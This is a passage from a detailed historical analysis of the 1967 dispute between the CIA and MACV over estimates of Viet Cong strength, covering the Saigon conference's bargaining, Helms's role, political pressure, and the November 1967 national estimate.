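Most of the direct evidence for a 300,000 ceiling comes through CIA officers. Carver inferred the order from the behaviour of MACV's officers and did not report seeing one. Allen was the source for both what Hawkins said in July and a later admission by Graham, who told him years afterwards that "of course" he had not believed the 300,000 figure and had defended it because it was "the command position". Allen was Adams's strongest supporter, so his word alone may not be enough. But Hawkins himself later testified to the same effect, and Abrams's cable came from MACV's own headquarters. Abrams named no ceiling in it, but he asked for a change in the categories that would keep the total near 299,000.

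MACV's own figures also support this. In May its official order of battle was 292,000. By the Saigon conference it had raised its count of political cadre from 39,000 to 85,000, close to the CIA's estimate, and added 4,000 regulars and 4,000 service troops. These changes alone would have raised the total to 346,000. But MACV had also replaced its count of 113,000 irregulars, which included guerrillas, with a count of 65,000 that covered only guerrillas. That lowered the total by 48,000, to 298,000.

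Each of these changes has an innocent explanation. The old cadre figure was out of date and too low, and one could honestly argue that part-time villagers were not soldiers. But a command that was removing people because they were not soldiers would surely have removed the political cadre first, and in September MACV still included 85,000 of them in its total. The changes make sense together given the ceiling, because an increase in one category required a cut in another.

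### What the agreement changed

Walsh attached a table to his 1975 statement showing the figures at each stage. The second column is what MACV submitted in Saigon.

| Category | August draft | MACV | Conference agreement | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars (main and local) | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
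| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| *Military subtotal* | 221,000–281,000 | 213,000 | 224,000–249,000 | 223,000–248,000 |
| Political cadre | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Irregulars | 120,000 | no number | no number | no number |
| **Total** | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 299,000–334,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

The total fell by 132,000 at the low end and 157,000 at the high end between the August draft and the agreement. Subtracting one column from the other, line by line, shows which lines account for the drop.

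| Category | Change at the low end | Change at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars (main and local) | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Administrative services | −5,000 | −20,000 |
| Guerrillas | +10,000 | −10,000 |
| Political cadre | −15,000 | −5,000 |
| Irregulars | −120,000 | −120,000 |
| **Total** | −132,000 | −157,000 |

Leaving out a number for irregulars accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall at the low end of the estimate and three-quarters at the high end. Everything else the delegates argued over in Saigon lowered the estimate by a net 12,000 at the low end and 37,000 at the high end.

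MACV also made concessions. It had opened with estimates of 65,000 guerrillas and 29,000 service troops, and it accepted 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas and 35,000 to 40,000 service troops. MACV therefore went beyond the offer Davidson had presented as final, and the top of the agreed range, 334,000, was well above the ceiling. The low end, however, was only 1,000 above MACV's opening total, because a cut in the estimate for political cadre cancelled most of the increases.

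That cut is the oddest entry in the table. The Washington draft had 90,000 cadre and MACV had 85,000, but the agreed range started at 75,000, which is below both figures and so cannot have come from splitting the difference. With MACV's 85,000 as the minimum, the low end of the total would have been 309,000. With 75,000 it was 299,000, the figure Abrams said the command had been giving to the press. The match may be a coincidence, and new evidence on the cadre could have come up during the week.

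### Trading a category

A compromise figure for the irregulars, like the one the delegates sought for the service troops, would have pushed the total over the ceiling of 300,000. The low estimates for the other categories already added up to 299,000, which left room for only 1,000 irregulars, too few for anyone to have defended. Counting half of the CIA's 120,000 irregulars would have brought the low end of the total to 359,000, and counting only a quarter would have brought it to 329,000.

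Leaving the line blank solved this problem and was easier to agree to than a very low number. If MACV had proposed 10,000 irregulars, Adams could have answered with the captured report from Binh Dinh, which listed about five times as many guerrillas and militiamen in one province. A blank line contained no figure that a captured document could contradict. The two sides could also agree to it without the CIA saying that its figure of 120,000 was wrong or MACV showing that it was. But a reader who added up the column would get the same total as if there were no irregulars.

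In return, or at least at the same time, MACV accepted higher figures for guerrillas and service troops. In this sense the two sides traded a category. Evidence about village militia has no bearing on how many medics and supply troops the Viet Cong had, so researchers would ordinarily settle the two questions separately. But because the total was fixed in advance, a negotiator could accept a higher figure for supply troops once the militia was no longer counted.

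Walsh describes the outcome in two ways that do not fit together well. He writes that neither side could convince the other about either the service troops or the irregulars. He then says that the decision to print no number for the irregulars reflected a "general agreement" that the information was too poor to estimate them with much confidence. Everyone may well have agreed that the evidence was weak, but they could still have disagreed about whether to print a rough figure.

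There is a respectable argument for giving no number for the irregulars. R. Jack Smith, then the CIA's Deputy Director for Intelligence, later called the agreement "a highly enlightened formulation". He thought it would have been intellectually dishonest to insist on the higher figure when it rested on "spongy" evidence and a complex method. Walsh adds that the delegates agreed to describe the irregulars in words, so that readers would understand these forces were a substantial factor in the war.

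But weak evidence was a reason to qualify a number, as the delegates did for the administrative services. They had little confidence in the size of that category, but they printed 35,000 to 40,000 in the estimate as a minimum. They could have given the irregulars a range of, say, 60,000 to 150,000 with a similar warning. MACV also could not easily maintain that irregulars were impossible to count. After the conference, the CIA's Saigon station observed that the command was still "officially carrying the ridiculous figure of 112,760 irregulars", which it had been using since 1966.

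MACV's argument that the militia was not part of the military threat had a similar weakness. The lower half of the table was for "other organizations" and already included a number for the political cadre. Adding a figure for irregulars in the next row would not have classified them as soldiers.

In 1968, General Wheeler complained to the new Secretary of Defense, Clark Clifford, that the CIA again wanted numbers for the self-defense forces, the secret self-defense forces and the Assault Youth (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*). He said the agency was relying on "essentially the same evidence and argumentation" as in 1967. Wheeler meant this as an objection, since the agencies had already agreed on lower figures, but it also implies that the talks in Saigon had not refuted that evidence.

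### A rug bazaar, or a fair compromise?

Adams said that the conference had haggled over facts. In his *Harper's* article he also said that the delegation had accepted the military's numbers. Walsh, describing the same table of figures as Adams, replied in his statement that the results "show clearly that the military numbers were not, in fact, accepted".

Haggling is a good description of how the CIA and MACV settled the figure for the administrative services. The CIA lowered its estimate from 75,000 to 100,000 in May to 40,000 to 60,000 in the August draft, and then accepted 35,000 to 40,000. MACV went from 25,000 in May to 29,000, and then accepted the same range. Some of this movement may reflect better evidence, particularly the CIA's large reduction between May and August. But the middle of the agreed range, 37,500, is 2,000 below the halfway point between MACV's 29,000 and the August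 draft's midpoint of 50,000. Since Walsh himself says that neither side persuaded the other, the final figure is hard to explain except by bargaining.

The guerrilla figures give Adams less support, because the CIA did rather well on them. The delegates narrowed the draft's range of 60,000 to 100,000 to 70,000 to 90,000. The midpoint stayed at 80,000, and MACV's own figure of 65,000 fell outside the new range.

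Walsh bases his case on the military categories, saying that the agreed figures for regulars (main and local forces), service troops and guerrillas were within the range of the August draft. The guerrilla figure was, and so was the subtotal, at 224,000 to 249,000 against the draft's 221,000 to 281,000. But the delegates adopted MACV's figure of 119,000 for the regulars unchanged, which was outside the draft's range, and the top of the agreed range for service troops only just reached the bottom of the draft's.

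The CIA's claim looks strongest when the irregulars are left out. Without them, the draft's range was 311,000 to 371,000, with a midpoint of 341,000. MACV's estimate was 298,000, and the midpoint of the agreement was 316,500. MACV moved up by 18,500 and the CIA moved down by 24,500, which is close to an even split.

With the irregulars included again, the draft's midpoint is 461,000. MACV still moved by 18,500, but the CIA moved by 144,500, almost nine-tenths of the distance between them. MACV wanted the estimate to give no number for the largest item in dispute, and it gave none. Walsh could say that the military's numbers were not accepted, but only because the military had not offered a number for that item.

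Adams's metaphor also misses that the agreement left the irregulars without a number, whereas two people haggling over a rug move towards each other's price. Mark Stout, in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* (2015), writes that Carver accepted the military's numbers with the caveat that the irregulars would go unquantified. Leaving them unquantified was Carver's main concession, though "caveat" makes it sound like something he held back.

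The published estimate put the maximum for enemy military forces at 248,000, almost the same as the 249,000 agreed in Saigon. Stout and Ford also both say that MACV forced the numbers down again after Saigon, to a final total of 208,000, but that total counts only 118,000 regulars and 90,000 guerrillas. It leaves out up to 40,000 administrative service troops, a category the 249,000 included. The agencies spent two more months coordinating the text and clashed repeatedly over the irregulars, but the figures in Walsh's table changed by only 1,000 between the agreement and the published estimate, in the main and local forces.

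## Why the CIA gave way

On 10 September Carver told Helms that MACV's officers were acting under orders. Three days later he told Helms that he had met their main demand, though nobody had found new evidence about the Viet Cong militia in the meantime. Participants and historians have variously attributed the concession to an order from Helms, the CIA's other quarrels with the military, fear of the press, honest doubt about the figures, and a disagreement over definitions.

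### The cable from Helms

Adams wrote in *Harper's* that on the third day of the conference the delegation received a cable from Helms that, "for all its euphemisms", left it no choice but to accept the military's numbers. Komer later said that Carver compromised "because that's what Helms told him to do". Helms's biographer, Thomas Powers, dates the cable to 11 September and gives the code names, KNIGHT for Helms and FUNARO for Carver, but he says Helms ordered Carver only to reach agreement. In its 1975 statement replying to Adams, the CIA said "There was no such cable", but it had checked that statement with Carver, who had a personal stake in the matter.

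The CIA has since declassified a cable that Helms sent Carver on 11 September, and Reinstein (2018) prints its text in *The Way a Drunk Uses a Lamp Post*. Helms agreed that Carver should stay until he had seen both Westmoreland and Komer, asked to hear the outcome, and added that the team "should not repeat not leave for Washington until we give approval". He mentioned no figures. Reinstein found no record of a second cable and concludes that Carver changed his position without an explicit order.

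This cable could account for much of what the witnesses remembered. The conference opened on 9 September, so the 11th was its third day, as Adams recalled, and Powers gives the same date. Carver had already proposed to stay and see Westmoreland, so Helms may simply have been approving his plan. But an analyst who knew Helms wanted an agreement, and now learned that he could not go home without permission, might well have taken the cable as a polite instruction to settle. "Euphemisms" would be a strange word for a direct order. If this was the cable Adams meant, the CIA was right in 1975 to deny that there was an order, but what it said about the cable was misleading.

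The other testimony is mostly second-hand or self-interested. Layton, the analyst at the Saigon station, had heard of an order but never saw one. Carver said he "saw Westy and suggested the deal", then told Helms what he was going to do and received no orders. R. Jack Smith, the Deputy Director for Intelligence, recalled that Helms told Carver to follow his own best judgement. That instruction is not in the released cable either, so Smith may have been paraphrasing, or another message may be missing. In any case, Carver made the deal subject to Helms's approval, and Helms approved it.

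In a 1992 recollection that Ford quotes, Helms could not remember ordering Carver to strike a bargain, but said that Carver already knew his views. Helms thought they had to agree on figures and get the question "off the board", and "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to". He had been telling Carver this since the spring. Around the beginning of May, after reading a note by Carver on how to count the enemy, Helms urged him to "move to get agreement from the military". MACV was refusing to go much above 300,000, so Helms did not need to tell Carver whose figures to accept.

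### What Helms stood to lose

Helms had only just gained real access to the President. Hathaway and Smith's *Richard Helms as Director of Central Intelligence* traces this access to June 1967, when the CIA correctly forecast the timing, length and outcome of Israel's Six-Day War. Johnson then made him a regular guest at the Tuesday lunches where he discussed policy with his closest advisers. Of Helms's two immediate predecessors, John McCone had resigned after Johnson stopped listening to him, and Raborn never gained much influence. Reinstein argues that Helms was protecting his new position, and that news of a much larger enemy would have been especially unwelcome to Johnson.

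The CIA was also fighting the military over the bombing of North Vietnam. Its analysts had repeatedly concluded that the campaign was not significantly slowing the movement of men and supplies to the South. In August, McNamara used their work to argue against escalation before a Senate committee, and he had Helms review his testimony beforehand. The Joint Chiefs wanted fewer restrictions on targets. Powers thought this struggle "made the OB fight look like a mild disagreement", and that Helms "just did not want to fight about the OB along with everything else". Ford suggests Helms may also have wanted to avoid tying the agency's reputation to figures other officials considered extreme.

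Most of this is inference from Helms's circumstances, but he had accommodated Johnson on another matter that year without being ordered to. After a CIA officer gave senators figures for civilian casualties from the bombing, Johnson took Helms by the arm and said that if Helms ever felt the urge to testify on the subject, he hoped Helms would come by for a drink the afternoon before. The next morning Helms told the whole agency to avoid the subject.

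Helms did send the President some bad news. On 12 September, while Carver was still negotiating, he sent Johnson a paper on the consequences of failure in Vietnam, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* describes as the work of analysts in the Office of National Estimates. They thought the risks were considerable, but judged that defeat would be a temporary setback and that the United States would keep its essential strength. Helms marked the paper for the President alone and assured him in the covering letter that "we are not defeatist out here". Three days earlier, he had sent Johnson a list of American achievements in Vietnam, at Johnson's request.

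So Helms would deliver an unwelcome judgement privately. But a national estimate went to several agencies and might leak, and an open split in it would show that he had failed to settle the quarrel. Hathaway and Smith report that Helms withdrew the draft from the Intelligence Board's agenda early in July and again in late August, when it displayed the disagreement prominently. He thought such a large split was not useful. On 7 November, when Kent told him that dissenting footnotes were ready for approval, he replied that every effort should be made to avoid dissent.

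The minutes of that November meeting are better evidence of his motives than anything he or his critics said decades later. They show that he tried to remove disagreement from the text less than a week before the estimate appeared, but not that he chose MACV's number.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner, in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), finds it "extremely surprising" that the CIA accepted MACV's figures without recording its own view. Reinstein replies that footnotes often achieved little. In 1965 McNamara ignored an eight-page State Department dissent about the bombing, and Walt Rostow, later Johnson's national security adviser, dismissed a heavily footnoted estimate as evidence of "confusion at lower levels". This may explain why Helms saw little value in a footnote. But other readers could still read the dissent that McNamara ignored in 1965, and in 1967 he was one of the few senior officials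 who had asked for the CIA's own count.

The agencies that could most easily have dissented did not press the higher figure either. Reinstein finds that the State Department's intelligence bureau leaned towards the CIA's position, but its representative, Richard Teare, accepted the Saigon terms. The Defense Intelligence Agency had done its own analysis of captured documents, and one of its analysts, John Barrie Williams, later said it supported a total of 450,000 to 500,000. Graham told the agency that MACV was "the soldier in the field" and that the agency was obliged to support the command. Mescall (1995) concludes in *A Function of Command* that the agency could not challenge MACV's estimates despite considerable evidence that they were wrong. He traces this to the military principle that intelligence serves the commander.

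### Pressure over the "credibility gap"

The "credibility gap" was the distance between what the administration said about the war and what the public believed. Carver thought at the time that the dispute was really about this gap. In the cable where he complained of stonewalling, he told Helms that the root problems lay "much more in political public relations realm than in substantive difference".

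By Allen's account, Komer told Carver over dinner in Saigon, "Whatever the true O/B [order of battle] figure is, is beside the point." If the CIA published a much larger number, Komer said, "some dove in State" would leak it within hours and create a public disaster. Carver had reason to take him seriously, because Komer was his friend and was close to Johnson. Rostow also warned Johnson that the press would "latch on to previous underestimate" and revive talk of a credibility gap.

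The American ambassador in Saigon, Ellsworth Bunker, cabled the White House on 28 October that a leak would be "devastating" because the public would hear that the enemy was "much stronger than ever" despite all the American successes. The cable shows that the most senior American civilian in Vietnam shared the command's fear and that the fear persisted while the agencies were finishing the estimate. It cannot explain why Carver made the agreement, because Bunker sent it six weeks later.

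Ford thinks this pressure was decisive, and that Carver gave way because more senior officials, who feared the political consequences of a higher total, were united against him. Officers at the CIA's own Saigon station had also tended to defend MACV's ceilings for fear of embarrassment.

Hathaway and Smith, however, write that Helms received "no specific pressure from any source" to conform to Westmoreland's views. R. Jack Smith wrote their book's chapter on estimates, and in 1967 he had been responsible for signing off on this one. Despite this involvement, he may be right about Helms. When Johnson complained to Carver, "Can't you people get together?", he was demanding agreement, not a particular number. But Carver did come under specific pressure in Saigon, where Komer told him which total was politically unacceptable.

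Helms did not give way on everything. Around the same time, Rostow asked Allen for a study of pacification that showed progress and omitted the negative trends. Allen refused to take part in "cooking the books". Rostow then obtained a mixed assessment from another CIA office, cut out the unfavourable parts, and sent the rest to Johnson as "a useful assessment from the CIA". Allen wrote in his memoir that Helms offered to resign if Rostow forced Carver's staff to write the one-sided version.

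Rovner argues that leaders can usually ignore intelligence they dislike. They have more reason to press analysts to change it once they have publicly committed to a policy and face critics strong enough to threaten it, because an agreed estimate helps them show that experts support the policy. The events of 1967 fit this explanation well. Johnson had disregarded years of discouraging CIA papers without demanding that anyone rewrite them, but by late summer his officials were defending claims of progress against growing opposition at home.

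Rovner's account of how the CIA gave way is weaker. According to Reinstein, Rovner holds that Helms ordered Carver to accept MACV's position, but the released cable contains no such order. Much of the pressure also came from below the President. MACV supplied the figures for an estimate that readers would use to judge MACV's own progress, so its officers had a motive to keep the total down whether or not Johnson asked them to.

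### How far Carver was persuaded

Reinstein thinks that Westmoreland, Komer and Davidson won Carver over on the irregulars. After a private dinner with Westmoreland and Komer, which he called "most useful", Carver cabled Helms that these forces had "unquestionably suffered attrition" since 1966 and were largely unarmed. He also admitted that the CIA's measurements "were not all that firm". Carver was optimistic about the war. In March he had told Rostow there was a "considerably better than even chance" that American success would be obvious within eighteen months "to all but the willfully obtuse". So he may have been readier than Adams to believe that the militia was declining.

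The evidence was poor. Smith defended the compromise by calling it "spongy", a word Carver had used first. Carver later explained that Americans called any "little guy in black pajamas" a guerrilla, while the Viet Cong meant a member of a unit under a village or district committee. An American analyst could therefore misread an accurate count of guerrillas in a captured report. On service troops, Adams had two captured documents and an argument from the number of support troops that American forces needed. MACV's analysts relied on one document, and Carver noticed that it contained a paragraph supporting Adams.

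Hyland said the exact numbers made little difference, which is different from doubting the evidence. Someone who doubts a figure has a reason to widen its range, but someone who thinks it unimportant has a reason to give way. By his own account, Helms thought the figure unimportant.

Carver was at most partly converted. On the 10th he had called Adams's case for counting the part-time forces "patently stronger than MACV's". In October he told a Pentagon spokesman that evidence was still coming in that the Viet Cong made "considerable use" of irregulars and quite often gave them combat tasks. In December, according to its 1975 statement, the CIA used the agreed numbers in an assessment but warned that they were too low and left out sizeable parts of the enemy's organisation.

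Carver's explanation of the omission in 1967 differed from the agency's in 1975. Walsh's statement for the agency said that everyone agreed the information was too poor for a confident estimate. But the day after the agreement, Carver wrote to Bunker, in CIA's *Agreement on Viet Cong Strength Figures* (1967), that Westmoreland felt strongly that a number "could be taken and used out of context". That objection was to how people would use an estimate, and would have applied equally to an accurate one. Carver added that the total of the remaining categories was "meaningless and misleading", and promised that Washington's publications would not use it.

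He attached a table of each side's offers, which explains the cut in political cadre. The low end of the agreed range, 75,000 to 85,000, was below both sides' opening figures. But by 11 September MACV was proposing 70,000 to 80,000 and Carver's team 80,000 to 90,000, and the agreed range was midway between those offers. On guerrillas, both sides proposed 75,000 to 95,000 that day and then settled on 70,000 to 90,000, 5,000 lower at each end. The low end of the total was 299,000, midway between MACV's 289,000 and the Washington team's 309,000, so its match with the figure Abrams said the press had been given may be a coincidence. But doubts about evidence do not explain why both sides abandoned a range for guerrillas that they had agreed on.

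Carver also conceded more than he had told Helms he honestly could. He had described an estimate of 35,000 to 45,000 service troops as giving "all the ground we can without violating our professional integrity", but the next day he agreed to 35,000 to 40,000.

### Definitions and the case for MACV

Wirtz's view that the two sides were defining the enemy differently could explain why they were so far apart without anyone being dishonest. But it does not explain why officers cited by Moïse compiled official estimates they did not believe. Moïse also calls "preposterous" Wirtz's suggestion that the later Tet Offensive showed that MACV's estimates of combat forces were too large.

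Politics also influenced MACV's definition of enemy strength. Reinstein reports that MACV's delegates at Honolulu agreed to raise their estimates to account for irregulars and political personnel, provided that MACV kept sole control of the order of battle. MACV insisted on excluding the militia only after its own research had produced a much higher count. In September, Komer objected that including the militia would push the total over 400,000, an objection he would not have had if the militia had been small.

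Thomas Cubbage, a former military intelligence officer, sided against CBS in a 1989 essay that asked whether policy demands had corrupted intelligence. The record offers real support for that side. Adams used prisoner interrogations to help estimate the size of units, while MACV's analysts used them only to establish which units were present. Helms later called prisoner interrogations "notoriously unreliable". This is a good reason to be cautious about Adams's numbers, but it does not justify deciding on the total before examining the evidence.

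### Falsifying, redefining and signing

Critics of the estimate often conflate falsifying a count, choosing a narrower definition, and agreeing to a text one does not believe. An officer falsifies a count when he gives a category a figure he thinks is wrong. The evidence of falsification concerns MACV's intelligence staff, above all Hawkins, who later testified about it, and Graham, if Allen remembered Graham's admission correctly. There is no comparable evidence that Carver or Helms altered a CIA count. Hathaway and Smith cite a 1984 CIA-sponsored study that found no evidence that the strength estimates were deliberately manipulated for political purposes. That is a fair finding about Helms, but it is hard to reconcile with what Hawkins said about his own work.

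A person can honestly choose a narrower definition and also like the result. Westmoreland, Abrams and Davidson all wanted to exclude the militia, and Westmoreland always said his main reason was military. Abrams's and Komer's cables are strong evidence of a political motive, but they do not prove that either man thought the militia belonged among the combat forces. The definition misleads readers only if they mistake the smaller total for the whole enemy, so the estimate's description of the people it left out mattered a great deal.

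The most accurate charge against the CIA is that its officers agreed to a text they did not believe. This fits Carver on the service troops, and probably on the irregulars. It is harder to apply to Helms, who by his own account had no particular figure in mind. Some of the estimators were plainly uneasy. After the delegation's trip to Saigon, a member of the Board of National Estimates, whom Reinstein identifies as Kent, asked Adams whether the CIA had "gone beyond the bounds of reasonable dishonesty". Adams replied that it had already done so in August, before the delegation left.

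## November 1967: what the estimate said and what the public was told

The estimate, *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam*, came out on 13 November 1967, two months after the agreement in Saigon. A document database lists it under the wrong title, as CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). The estimate was 29 pages long, classified top secret, and given limited distribution. A patient reader could work out from it that the enemy was a good deal larger than any total in the text, but someone in a hurry would more likely have remembered the much smaller numbers in the conclusions.

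### Seven groups and four figures

In paragraph 23 the CIA estimators listed the seven elements of the Communist organisation, from the regulars to the Assault Youth. In paragraph 24 they admitted that they had underestimated all of these except the regulars. They then gave no current figure for three of the underestimated groups, so a reader learned that earlier estimates of the militia had been too low but not by how much.

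CIA estimators were "reasonably confident" of 118,000 regulars. They could not be confident at all about the administrative services, and wrote that there were "at least 35,000-40,000", an odd minimum because it is itself a range. They also left out the service units that supported troops in the western highlands and the demilitarised zone from just across the borders.

The estimate put the number of guerrillas at 70,000 to 90,000. In paragraph 30, it acknowledged that Communist documents from early 1966 claimed 170,000 to 180,000, but called that figure "almost certainly exaggerated" because the Communists sometimes listed other groups as guerrillas and low-level Viet Cong reporting was of uncertain accuracy. It put the "hard core" of the political cadre at about 75,000 to 85,000.

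Paragraphs 32 to 36 describe the irregulars without counting them. The CIA estimators wrote that they could not estimate the present size of these groups with any confidence. They added that some documents suggested the self-defense forces had numbered about 150,000 in early 1966, but that the irregulars had since "unquestionably" suffered substantial attrition and declined in quality. This was a retreat from the CIA's plan in August, when it said in a footnote to its companion paper on Viet Cong recruitment, *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, that new figures for several groups, including the self-defense forces, would appear in this estimate.

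In paragraph 37 the estimators added up part of the list, combining regulars, service troops and guerrillas into a "Military Force" of at least 223,000 to 248,000. They refused to add the rest because a sum of people with such different missions and skills would mislead. They warned, however, that the whole organisation was "of course considerably greater" than the Military Force.

Later writers have taken three different totals from this one paper, depending on where they stopped adding.

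| Upper total | What it includes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 208,000 | 118,000 regulars and 90,000 guerrillas | Adding two figures in the conclusions |
| 248,000 | The same, plus 40,000 service troops | Paragraph 37 |
| 333,000 | The same, plus 85,000 political cadre | Adding the cadre from paragraph 31, as Walsh did in 1975 |

All three sums are correct, but none is the enemy's total strength. The estimators wrote "at least" before 248,000, so that figure is not strictly a maximum, though the words are easy to leave out when copying the number.

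The conclusions changed late in the drafting. In the conclusions of its 21 October draft, the CIA gave no strength figures and wrote only that Communist strength had declined over the past year, probably most at the lowest levels. By 13 November it had added the figures of 118,000 regulars and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, and a statement that guerrilla numbers had fallen substantially from an estimated peak in about early 1966. The estimators gave no figure for the peak. They had said in their introductory note that the data were too poor to reconstruct past strength, so it is unclear how they knew that the fall was substantial. They had better grounds for saying that guerrilla numbers had fallen at all, since losses were rising and the Viet Cong were losing control of populated areas.

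The numbers were at the front of the paper, but the warning that they covered only part of the enemy was in paragraph 37, on page 20.

### A lower total than in 1966

The national estimate of 7 July 1966, *North Vietnamese Military Potential for Fighting in South Vietnam*, put the total Communist force in the South at 260,000 to 280,000. An official who remembered that figure in November 1967 would have thought the enemy had shrunk. Setting the two papers side by side shows why he should not have relied on the totals. The subtotals and sums here were calculated by adding the estimators' own figures.

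| Category | July 1966 | November 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 101,000 | 118,000 |
| Support or service troops | 17,000–18,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 100,000–120,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| *Subtotal* | 218,000–239,000 | 223,000–248,000 |
| Political cadre | 40,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| *Sum of all four* | 258,000–279,000 | 298,000–333,000 |
| **Total the estimators printed** | 260,000–280,000 | at least 223,000–248,000 |

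The printed total fell by 37,000 at the low end and 32,000 at the high end because the estimators counted the political cadre in 1966 and left them out in 1967. The sum of all four categories, including the cadre, rose by between 40,000 and 54,000.

In the guerrilla line, the 1966 range of 100,000 to 120,000 was almost certainly based on MACV's official figure of 112,760 for all irregulars, including militia. The 1967 figure covered only guerrillas. The table therefore seems to show guerrilla numbers dropping by 30,000, although the estimators wrote in paragraph 30 that they had been underestimating the guerrillas.

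Relabelling did not account for all of the decline, however. In 1966 the estimators had expected the regular force to reach about 125,000 by the end of that year and possibly more than 150,000 by the end of 1967. In October 1967 it stood at 118,000, somewhat below its level a year earlier. The evidence for this category was the best of any, and it supports the conclusion that the Communists had a serious manpower problem.

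### Four objections from the Air Force

The Air Force representative attached two dissents and two reservations to the October draft, including the dissent about enemy supply systems. All four notes were gone by November, but the sentences they objected to were not all treated the same way.

- **Supply systems.** To the disputed sentence of the CIA draft, the CIA estimators added in the final version that the expansion gave the Communists more flexibility "to cope with the effects of air interdiction". The sentence still meant that supplies were getting through, but it now acknowledged the bombing.
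- **Manpower in the North.** The Air Force dissented from an entire paragraph, as the CIA draft records. It contained an estimate that Hanoi could call up another 100,000 to 200,000 men besides the annual draft class. The drafters had also said, in the CIA text of October, that they had no convincing evidence of a major effort to drain manpower from outside farming. That remark went. In its place the CIA estimators wrote that the manpower problem was "growing more serious" but still manageable, and they kept the number.
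- **Casualties from air strikes.** The Air Force reserved its position on a sentence in the CIA draft saying that there was little firm evidence of how many infiltrators the bombing had killed or wounded. The CIA estimators cut the sentence.
- **Infiltration in 1966.** The CIA drafters thought that infiltration had slackened after July 1966 and that the regular force had apparently reached its planned size. Here the Air Force got nothing. The CIA text of November has the same wording without the reservation.

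The Air Force gave up four notes and got changes in three passages. No surviving paper shows that the two sides agreed to this exchange, but it is what one would expect after Helms told Kent on 7 November to make every effort to avoid dissent. Some of the changes may well have been improvements. But cutting the sentence about the casualty evidence was a loss, because an official weighing the bombing campaign needed to know how poor that evidence was.

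Paragraphs 23 to 37, which give the strength figures, contain no agency footnotes. Agencies were using footnotes as leverage on the same estimate in the same weeks. An Air Force officer, for example, could get a sentence about truck routes rewritten by threatening one. But only an agency could enter a footnote, and the agencies that might have defended a higher count had accepted the Saigon terms in September. Adams, who thought the total was too low by a couple of hundred thousand, therefore could not make the same threat.

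Earlier Vietnam estimates had also become more optimistic between draft and publication. In February 1963, according to Ford, John McCone, then Director, sent back a draft that described "very great weaknesses" in the South Vietnamese war effort and told the estimators to find out what senior policymakers thought. In April they wrote that Communist progress "has been blunted". The estimators of 1967 kept somewhat more of their doubts in the text than those of 1963 had.

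### Adams tests the guerrilla figure

Adams signed his memorandum on 9 November, four days before the estimate appeared. With Carver's permission, he sent copies to the Board of National Estimates and to offices in the CIA's intelligence directorate, so the people responsible for the estimate had a chance to read it.

Adams began with the introductory note, whose draft said that American information had improved substantially in the past year. He thought this accurate but misleading. A reader would have supposed that the evidence was new, but the great improvement had come in late 1965 and 1966, when American troops began capturing documents in quantity, and studies from 1966 had already produced much the same results. In his CIA memorandum he complained that the intelligence community had neglected both the irregulars and the political apparatus, whose size it had not researched until late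 1966.

On the administrative services he set out what had happened to the figure from draft to draft:

1. 75,000 to 100,000
2. 50,000 to 75,000
3. 40,000 to 60,000
4. "at least 35–40,000", with a remark that the number could be considerably higher
5. the same range, without the remark

The middle of the range fell from 87,500 to 37,500. Adams thought the evidence could support perhaps double the final figure. One of MACV's own specialists had speculated in August that the organisation tables for these services allowed for as many as 100,000 people. Units are usually below their paper strength, and Adams noted that Viet Cong infantry was thought to be at about 70 percent. Applying that rate to the 100,000 gives 70,000, about double the final figure, but nobody knew whether supply units were as full as infantry units.

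His most careful argument concerned the guerrillas, where he tested the estimate against population. It goes as follows:

- Captured documents gave at least 170,000 guerrillas in early 1966.
- If that was right, and 70,000 to 90,000 remained, the force had shrunk by 47 to 59 percent.
- The Saigon government's figures for people under Viet Cong control fell from 3,358,000 in December 1965 to 2,312,000 in August 1967, a drop of 31 percent.
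- A 31 percent cut in 170,000 leaves about 117,000.

Adams did not write out the last step, but its result is close to his recommendation that the top of the range should be at least 120,000. In case the documents exaggerated, he also tried a lower starting point of 150,000, which still gave a decline of 40 to 53 percent. The result also did not depend on the Saigon government's idea of control, since the Viet Cong's own figures implied a similar fall, from 5 million people to about 3.5 million.

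The test assumes that guerrilla numbers and population decline together. Adams argued that guerrilla numbers should, if anything, have held up better, because the people leaving Viet Cong areas were disproportionately children and old people, and because the Communists had been trying since late 1966 to rebuild the guerrilla force. The estimators had an answer in their paragraph on what was draining the guerrilla force. Guerrillas, unlike ordinary villagers, were dying in combat and moving up into the main and local forces, so their numbers could easily fall faster than the population they came from.

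How much faster depends on the starting figure. If guerrillas had declined by exactly 31 percent, a force of 70,000 to 90,000 in late 1967 would have been 101,000 to 130,000 in early 1966. The estimators' range can therefore be right only if the true early 1966 figure was 23 to 40 percent below the documents' 170,000, if the guerrillas declined by more than 31 percent, or through some combination of the two. Any of these is possible, but the estimators called the documents exaggerated without saying by how much, so a reader could not check their result.

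Adams also had a captured lesson plan, probably from early 1967, claiming that allied pacification had failed because it could not annihilate 150,000 guerrillas, though he conceded that the plan contained a good deal of propaganda. On 3 November, someone in Saigon had cabled that the top of the guerrilla range should be considerably higher. The CIA blacked out the sender's title before releasing the memorandum. On balance, the test suggests that 90,000 was low for an upper limit, but it cannot establish how many guerrillas there were.

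### Figures MACV already had

Adams's simpler objection to paragraph 36 was that MACV's intelligence staff had already estimated the size of the militia. A draft study dated September 1967 gave roughly 100,000 ordinary self-defense members and another 20,000 in the secret units. He considered these figures as good as other estimates in the paper, and wrote that he had "little sympathy with the political reasons" that had apparently kept them out.

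These figures are hard for defenders of the September agreement to explain. They add up to 120,000, the number for irregulars in the CIA's August draft. The same study seems to have put all irregulars at 185,000, which leaves 65,000 guerrillas, exactly what MACV submitted in Saigon. MACV was using one part of its own research in the Saigon talks while telling the CIA that the rest could not be known. The militia figure also passes Adams's population test. Reducing the 150,000 self-defense members of early 1966 by 31 percent gives 103,500, close to MACV's 100,000.

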